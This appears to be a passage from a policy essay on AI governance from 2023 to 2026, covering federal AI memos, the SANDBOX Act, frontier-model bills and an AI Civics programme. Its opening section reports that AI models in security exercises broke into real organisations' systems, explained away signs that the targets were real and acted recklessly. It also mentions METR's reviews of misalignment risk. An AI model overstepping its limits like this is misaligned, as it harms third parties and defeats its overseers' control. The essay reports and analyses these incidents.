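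The models were doing security exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target. They were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, dating from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. A much wider search then found no others as severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers deliberately gave a Claude model internet access and it took a series of unauthorised actions.

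In July Anthropic called its three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by September it had changed its mind. It found that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and had recklessly pursued their tasks when this could cause harm. In a simulated version of the task, the worst-performing model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned exercise.

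Part of what Haven called hypothetical has therefore happened. AI systems found and exploited weaknesses in real organisations' computers without being told to attack those organisations. The law firm Lowenstein thought that the July disclosures did not amount to an industry pattern but did show that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". The rest of Haven's scenario has not happened. None of these cases involved a power grid or a water supply, and Anthropic's models got in using basic techniques. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) objects to the word "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. The models' narrow focus on their exercises supports Moody's objection, but it did not make the break-ins less serious for the organisations affected.

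These break-ins weaken Haven's distinction between real and imagined harms, though they don't prove her wrong about the evidence available in 2023. They are documented harms by her own standard, so a law that starts from documented harms now has to cover them.

The best outside judgement on catastrophic risk partly supports each side. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a METR review from October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training, called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

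For Haven, a low risk of extinction is a good reason not to let it dominate the agenda. But a risk that is low because models are weak will not stay low as they get stronger. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to speeding up AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. That month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Waiting for direct evidence of catastrophic capability may leave little time to pass a law.

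The incidents most strongly support Haven's case for compulsory testing and disclosure. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, and might never have learned of them without the company's own review. Anthropic began that review only after OpenAI's disclosure, and Moody reports that OpenAI apparently knew of another incident for many months before making it public. Congress also had to rely on the companies' interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the misconfiguration and later backed away from that explanation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

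The break-ins also complicate Haven's case, because they happened during the kind of testing she wanted to make compulsory. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours with no human in the loop. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, partly because the company had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. A law that required more tests without also requiring secure test environments and live monitoring could lead to more break-ins.

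Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide what outsiders see. METR's October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much better access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That concern may justify keeping the evidence from competitors, but it doesn't justify keeping it from a regulator bound to secrecy. A reporting law like the one Haven asked for could require companies to hand it over.

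## 2024 to 2026: federal rules, their reversal and a turn to the public

### Biden's order and the first memo

Five weeks before Haven's Senate forum, the White House began doing some of what she wanted from Congress. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI. Two days later the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which carries out the president's policies inside the government, released a draft memo on how federal agencies may use AI.

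Friedler, Haven and Brian J. Chen, Data & Society's policy director, praised both documents in *How the AI Executive Order and OMB memo introduce accountability* (2023) because they "focus on current harms and not existential risk". That is true of the memo but only partly true of the order. Biden also invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies test their next-generation models for dangers such as bioweapons and cyberattacks and report the results to the government. People worried about catastrophe had been asking for much the same thing.

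The three authors liked this part of the order least. They found little justification for the size thresholds that determined which models companies had to test, and thought the drafters had copied them from a policy paper by OpenAI and others. They also objected that the order relied on red-teaming alone, in which a separate team attacks a system to find its flaws, and that the tests covered only national defence, though they acknowledged that this last limit came from the law Biden had used. In passing, they called the notion that generative AI will end humanity "overblown". Haven was milder in her own Senate statement three weeks later, where she granted that doomsday was a risk.

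OMB issued the final memo, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. The next day, Haven (2024) wrote in *The OMB Memo Shows That AI Can Be Governed* that readers should feel "cautiously optimistic". She took governing AI to mean that a society sets rules in consultation with the people most affected, enforces them, and holds anyone who breaks them to account. She thought Congress should copy the government's stance.

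### A benefits system under the memo

Imagine that a federal agency wants software to recommend which applications for disability benefits to refuse. (The home-care agency in the earlier example belonged to a state, so the memo would not have applied to it.) Putting together the memo itself, which Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, sent to agency heads as OMB's director, and the later analysis by Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, the agency would have had to go through roughly these steps:

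1. Decide whether the memo applies. National security systems and most research were exempt, but no system was too simple to count. OMB presumed that software controlling access to benefits affects people's rights. The strict duties applied only if the output was "a principal basis for a decision", so an agency could try to argue that its staff merely glanced at the score.
2. Write an impact assessment. It had to state what the software was for, what measurable good it would do (shorter waits, for instance), whether AI suited the task better than the alternatives, how good the data was and whom the system might harm.
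3. Test the software in realistic conditions, together with the staff who would use it, train those staff, and get an independent review.
4. Look for disparities between groups, reduce them, and consult the people affected. If the agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the software for decisions.
5. Keep monitoring after launch. The agency also had to notify people whom the system had affected badly, give them a way to opt out, and, "where practicable", let them appeal to a human being.
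6. List the system in a public inventory every year, with its risks and what the agency was doing about them.

An agency that had not done this by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system until it had.

Agencies could avoid the required practices mainly through waivers from a chief AI officer, whom each agency had to appoint. The officer could excuse a particular system from particular practices but had to make the justification public, and could also manage extensions of the deadline. Haven worried about this discretion, calling it "perhaps the weakest part of the policy" if it fell to someone who did not care about rights and safety. She had good reason to worry, because the same officer had to promote AI within the agency and advocate its benefits to the public. If the benefits software had cut a backlog from a year to a month, the officer deciding whether it could skip a test might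 also be its most enthusiastic supporter.

The public also could not enforce the memo. Young noted in a footnote that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public". A woman who never received the notice in step 5 could complain to the agency, but she could not sue under the memo, because the agency owed its duties to OMB. This was a large gap for Haven, who had spent 2023 asking for enforceable rights. She wrote more about the memo's reach, which was limited to federal agencies apart from its influence on their suppliers, and said the country most needed legislation.

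She also wanted independent researchers to monitor whether the rules worked. The public inventory was supposed to help them, but journalists and researchers had found that agencies left known systems out of earlier versions. The 2024 inventory had more than 2,000 entries, far too many for OMB's one technical office to oversee.

### What survived the change of president

In November 2023 Haven, Friedler and Chen warned that the next president could undo Biden's order, and President Trump did so in January 2025. He also revoked the racial-equity order that Haven and Friedler had cited to the Senate as a foundation for law. As Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains, the repeal did not affect what agencies had already done under Biden's AI order, so the OMB memo stayed in place. On 3 April 2025, four months after the deadline for the memo's duties, OMB replaced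 it with M-25-21.

Friedler and the law professor Selbst compared the new memo with the first and found "a surprising degree of continuity". Friedler had contributed to the first memo, so she had an interest in finding that her work had lasted, but the passages they quote side by side support this finding.

| | March 2024 memo | April 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with strict duties | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | One "high-impact" category with similar coverage |
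| Agency must comply or stop using the system | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, impact assessment and monitoring | Yes | Yes |
| Human review and appeal | Yes, where practicable | Yes |
| Notice to people badly affected | Yes | No |
| Opt-out | Yes | No |
| Discrimination | Agencies reduce harmful bias as well as unlawful discrimination | Agencies look for possible breaches of civil-rights law |

The agency must still test the software that helped refuse the woman's disability claim and give her an appeal. But under the second memo it no longer has to tell her that AI played a part. Other law may entitle her to a letter saying that her claim was refused, but it is hard for her to challenge a faulty score if she doesn't know there was one.

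The change on discrimination could matter more. Suppose the software, like the home-care software earlier, wrongly refuses Black claimants more often than white ones, although nobody designed it to treat them differently. The first memo required the agency to reduce the gap, while the second requires it to look for effects that may violate civil-rights law and apply "appropriate mitigations". But Trump has declared in another executive order that disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can discriminate through its effects alone, violates the Constitution. Friedler and Selbst call this a misstatement of the law, but an official who accepts Trump's claim could record the gap and do nothing about it.

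OMB also removed a range of educational systems from its list of presumed risks, including software that detects cheating, which the Blueprint had used as an example of harm. Another analysis, by the legal publication Lawfare, noted a change in purpose: the Biden administration had encouraged agencies to explore AI, while its successor made using AI to streamline services the default. Even safeguards whose wording is unchanged may be less effective when officials are under pressure to approve AI uses.

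The continuity is partly due to laws Congress passed in 2020 and 2022, which required OMB to issue guidance of this kind. At the end of his first term, Trump had also signed an order on AI principles that Biden never revoked, and some officials from that term came back. Friedler and Selbst add that, in practice, a government with thousands of AI systems needs some common instructions for applying broad principles to daily work.

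This supports Haven's argument for legislation, though not perfectly. The notice and opt-out duties rested on presidential policy and ended when the president changed. But Biden's order, not either statute, had called for minimum practices, and those outlasted the order. Her claim that government can write workable rules for AI has held up quite well. It is harder to say whether agencies follow the rules, since comparing two memos cannot show whether anyone switched off a system that failed.

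### The sandbox bill

In September 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act. A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product under relaxed rules for a limited time. The consumer group Public Citizen wrote in *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block* that the bill would let companies request a waiver from any federal regulation that touches on an AI product or service. If the responsible agency did not act within 90 days, the waiver would take effect automatically for up to two years, with extensions possible.

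A lender might want to use software that cannot give reasons for refusing a loan, although a federal regulation requires them. The software's supplier could apply for a waiver, which the agency could refuse. Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI 'Sandbox' to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025) reports another objection from Public Citizen, that the White House science office could override the heads of agencies. If the agency is too busy to answer within 90 days, the supplier gets the waiver anyway, so an agency that received sixty applications and had the staff to assess only forty in that time would let twenty through unexamined. Under the OMB memos, a federal agency that has not done its checks must stop, whereas Cruz's bill would let a company go ahead because the government had not done them.

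Chen and Haven opposed the bill in an op-ed, *Ted Cruz's AI Sandbox Enables Dangerous Self-Regulation, Not Innovation*. Data & Society's *Policy Engagement* (2024), a running list of the institute's policy work, credits the piece to both of them. The title repeats Haven's complaint about the pause letter, this time against a senator who wanted faster AI development.

Supporters saw the bill as a way to fix outdated rules. *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, described sandboxes as a way to encourage policy change where existing regulations or bureaucracy might hold back new products. In an endorsement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*, the chip designer Arm said it expected a transparent process under federal oversight to make regulation clearer and more predictable. Another supporter stressed start-ups and competition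 with China, and hoped to avoid a patchwork of fifty state laws. Avoiding that patchwork was part of Cruz's wider plans, but the bill itself left state law alone. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ban on state AI rules.

The supporters have a reasonable point that old rules may keep out safer automated systems, for example by assuming a human will sign every form. A supervised trial could also produce the kind of evidence about AI in actual use that Haven has asked for. But this works only if somebody reads the application and watches the trial, so the automatic approval is much harder to defend than the sandbox.

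### Congress in late 2026

By December 2026, debate in Congress had shifted towards the most capable models. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the newsletter Transformer described three major proposals, none of them law. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before developers release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

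That liability rule is the closest of these measures to redress. It would probably help a company whose computers a model had broken into more than a person whom software had wrongly denied benefits. Blocking a dangerous model doesn't stop a simple scoring system from treating Black claimants worse than white ones.

It is uncertain whether any of this has the votes to pass. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible coalitions. In one, progressive Democrats and populist Republicans would join to curb the big technology companies and slow AI development. In the other, members of both parties would work to speed up adoption and strengthen American leadership. Daniel Castro, who wrote the piece, calls the second group "pragmatic", which suggests he prefers it.

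### From AI literacy to AI Civics

Meanwhile, Haven had been writing and speaking more about political power. In October 2024 she and Ami Fields-Meyer, one of the White House officials who had introduced the Blueprint, published *AI's Alarming Trend Toward Illiberalism* in Foreign Policy. The reading list *Prepared for Knight Research Network Forum in Miami* includes it under the heading "AI as Illiberal". She later joined Megan Price, director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, on a podcast about how scientists stand up to authoritarianism, as the group reports in *Dr. Megan Price Explores Fact Finding in a Failed State*.

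On 9 February 2026 Haven's institute, Data & Society, announced a programme called AI Civics in *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026). The announcement is the institute's rather than Haven's own, but its aims are close to hers. The institute wants people to see AI as a part of civic life in which they have "rights, responsibilities, and avenues for collective action", and to learn how to influence the organisations that buy and build it.

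The announcement is mainly an argument against "AI literacy", the training that schools and employers offer so that people can keep up with the technology. The institute says that hardly anyone agrees on what the term means. It also thinks such training does not answer the questions people have, such as how software evaluates their job applications or whether a new data centre will raise their electricity bills. The institute quotes President Trump's order on AI education, which is about the skills to use and create AI.

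Its third objection is that vague training goals allow workers to be blamed for the lack of good jobs. Anuli Akanegbu, a researcher at the institute, studied workforce training in Atlanta and found that government and industry had never clearly defined AI literacy or the skills workers would need. She calls this "strategic abstraction". If nobody says exactly what workers have to learn, they can always be told that they have not learned enough. In Atlanta this burden falls on a mainly Black workforce.

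For example, if a school district wanted to buy cheating-detection software, a literacy class might teach pupils how the detector works and why it makes mistakes. A civics class would teach their parents when the school board votes on the contract, how to speak at the meeting, and how to ask for a clause that gives an accused pupil a hearing. Parents would still need some literacy to know what to ask for, and the institute says its workshops will complement skills training, which is a more sensible position than its polemic suggests.

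Its evidence of demand comes partly from a series of public events it held with the New York Public Library in autumn 2025. Audience members were anxious about AI, including those who used it every day, and many wanted practical ways to act together. People who attend a talk on AI are more likely than most to want that, so the events are weak evidence of how many others would join in. The announcement also cites workers who bargain over AI in their contracts and residents who fight data-centre permits.

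The programme is to run through 2029 and produce free teaching materials with local partners. It begins with libraries, and its first partner is the Digital Public Library of America, according to Data & Society's *AI Civics* page. Humanity AI, a coalition of philanthropic funders, pays for it.

Local politics can stop some projects. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), from the news site Political Wire, reported on the local votes of 3 November, of which CNBC counted 41 in ten states. These votes are refusal in Haven's sense, made by a whole town, although a company that loses one can look for another town. A school board or a union can set terms for the systems its own members face, but it cannot inspect a laboratory or write a national privacy law. Haven's institute has also kept working at the national level. In October 2026 the Roosevelt Institute (2026),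 a progressive think tank, announced that it and Haven's institute had chosen three residents to work on steering generative AI investment and policy towards the public interest.
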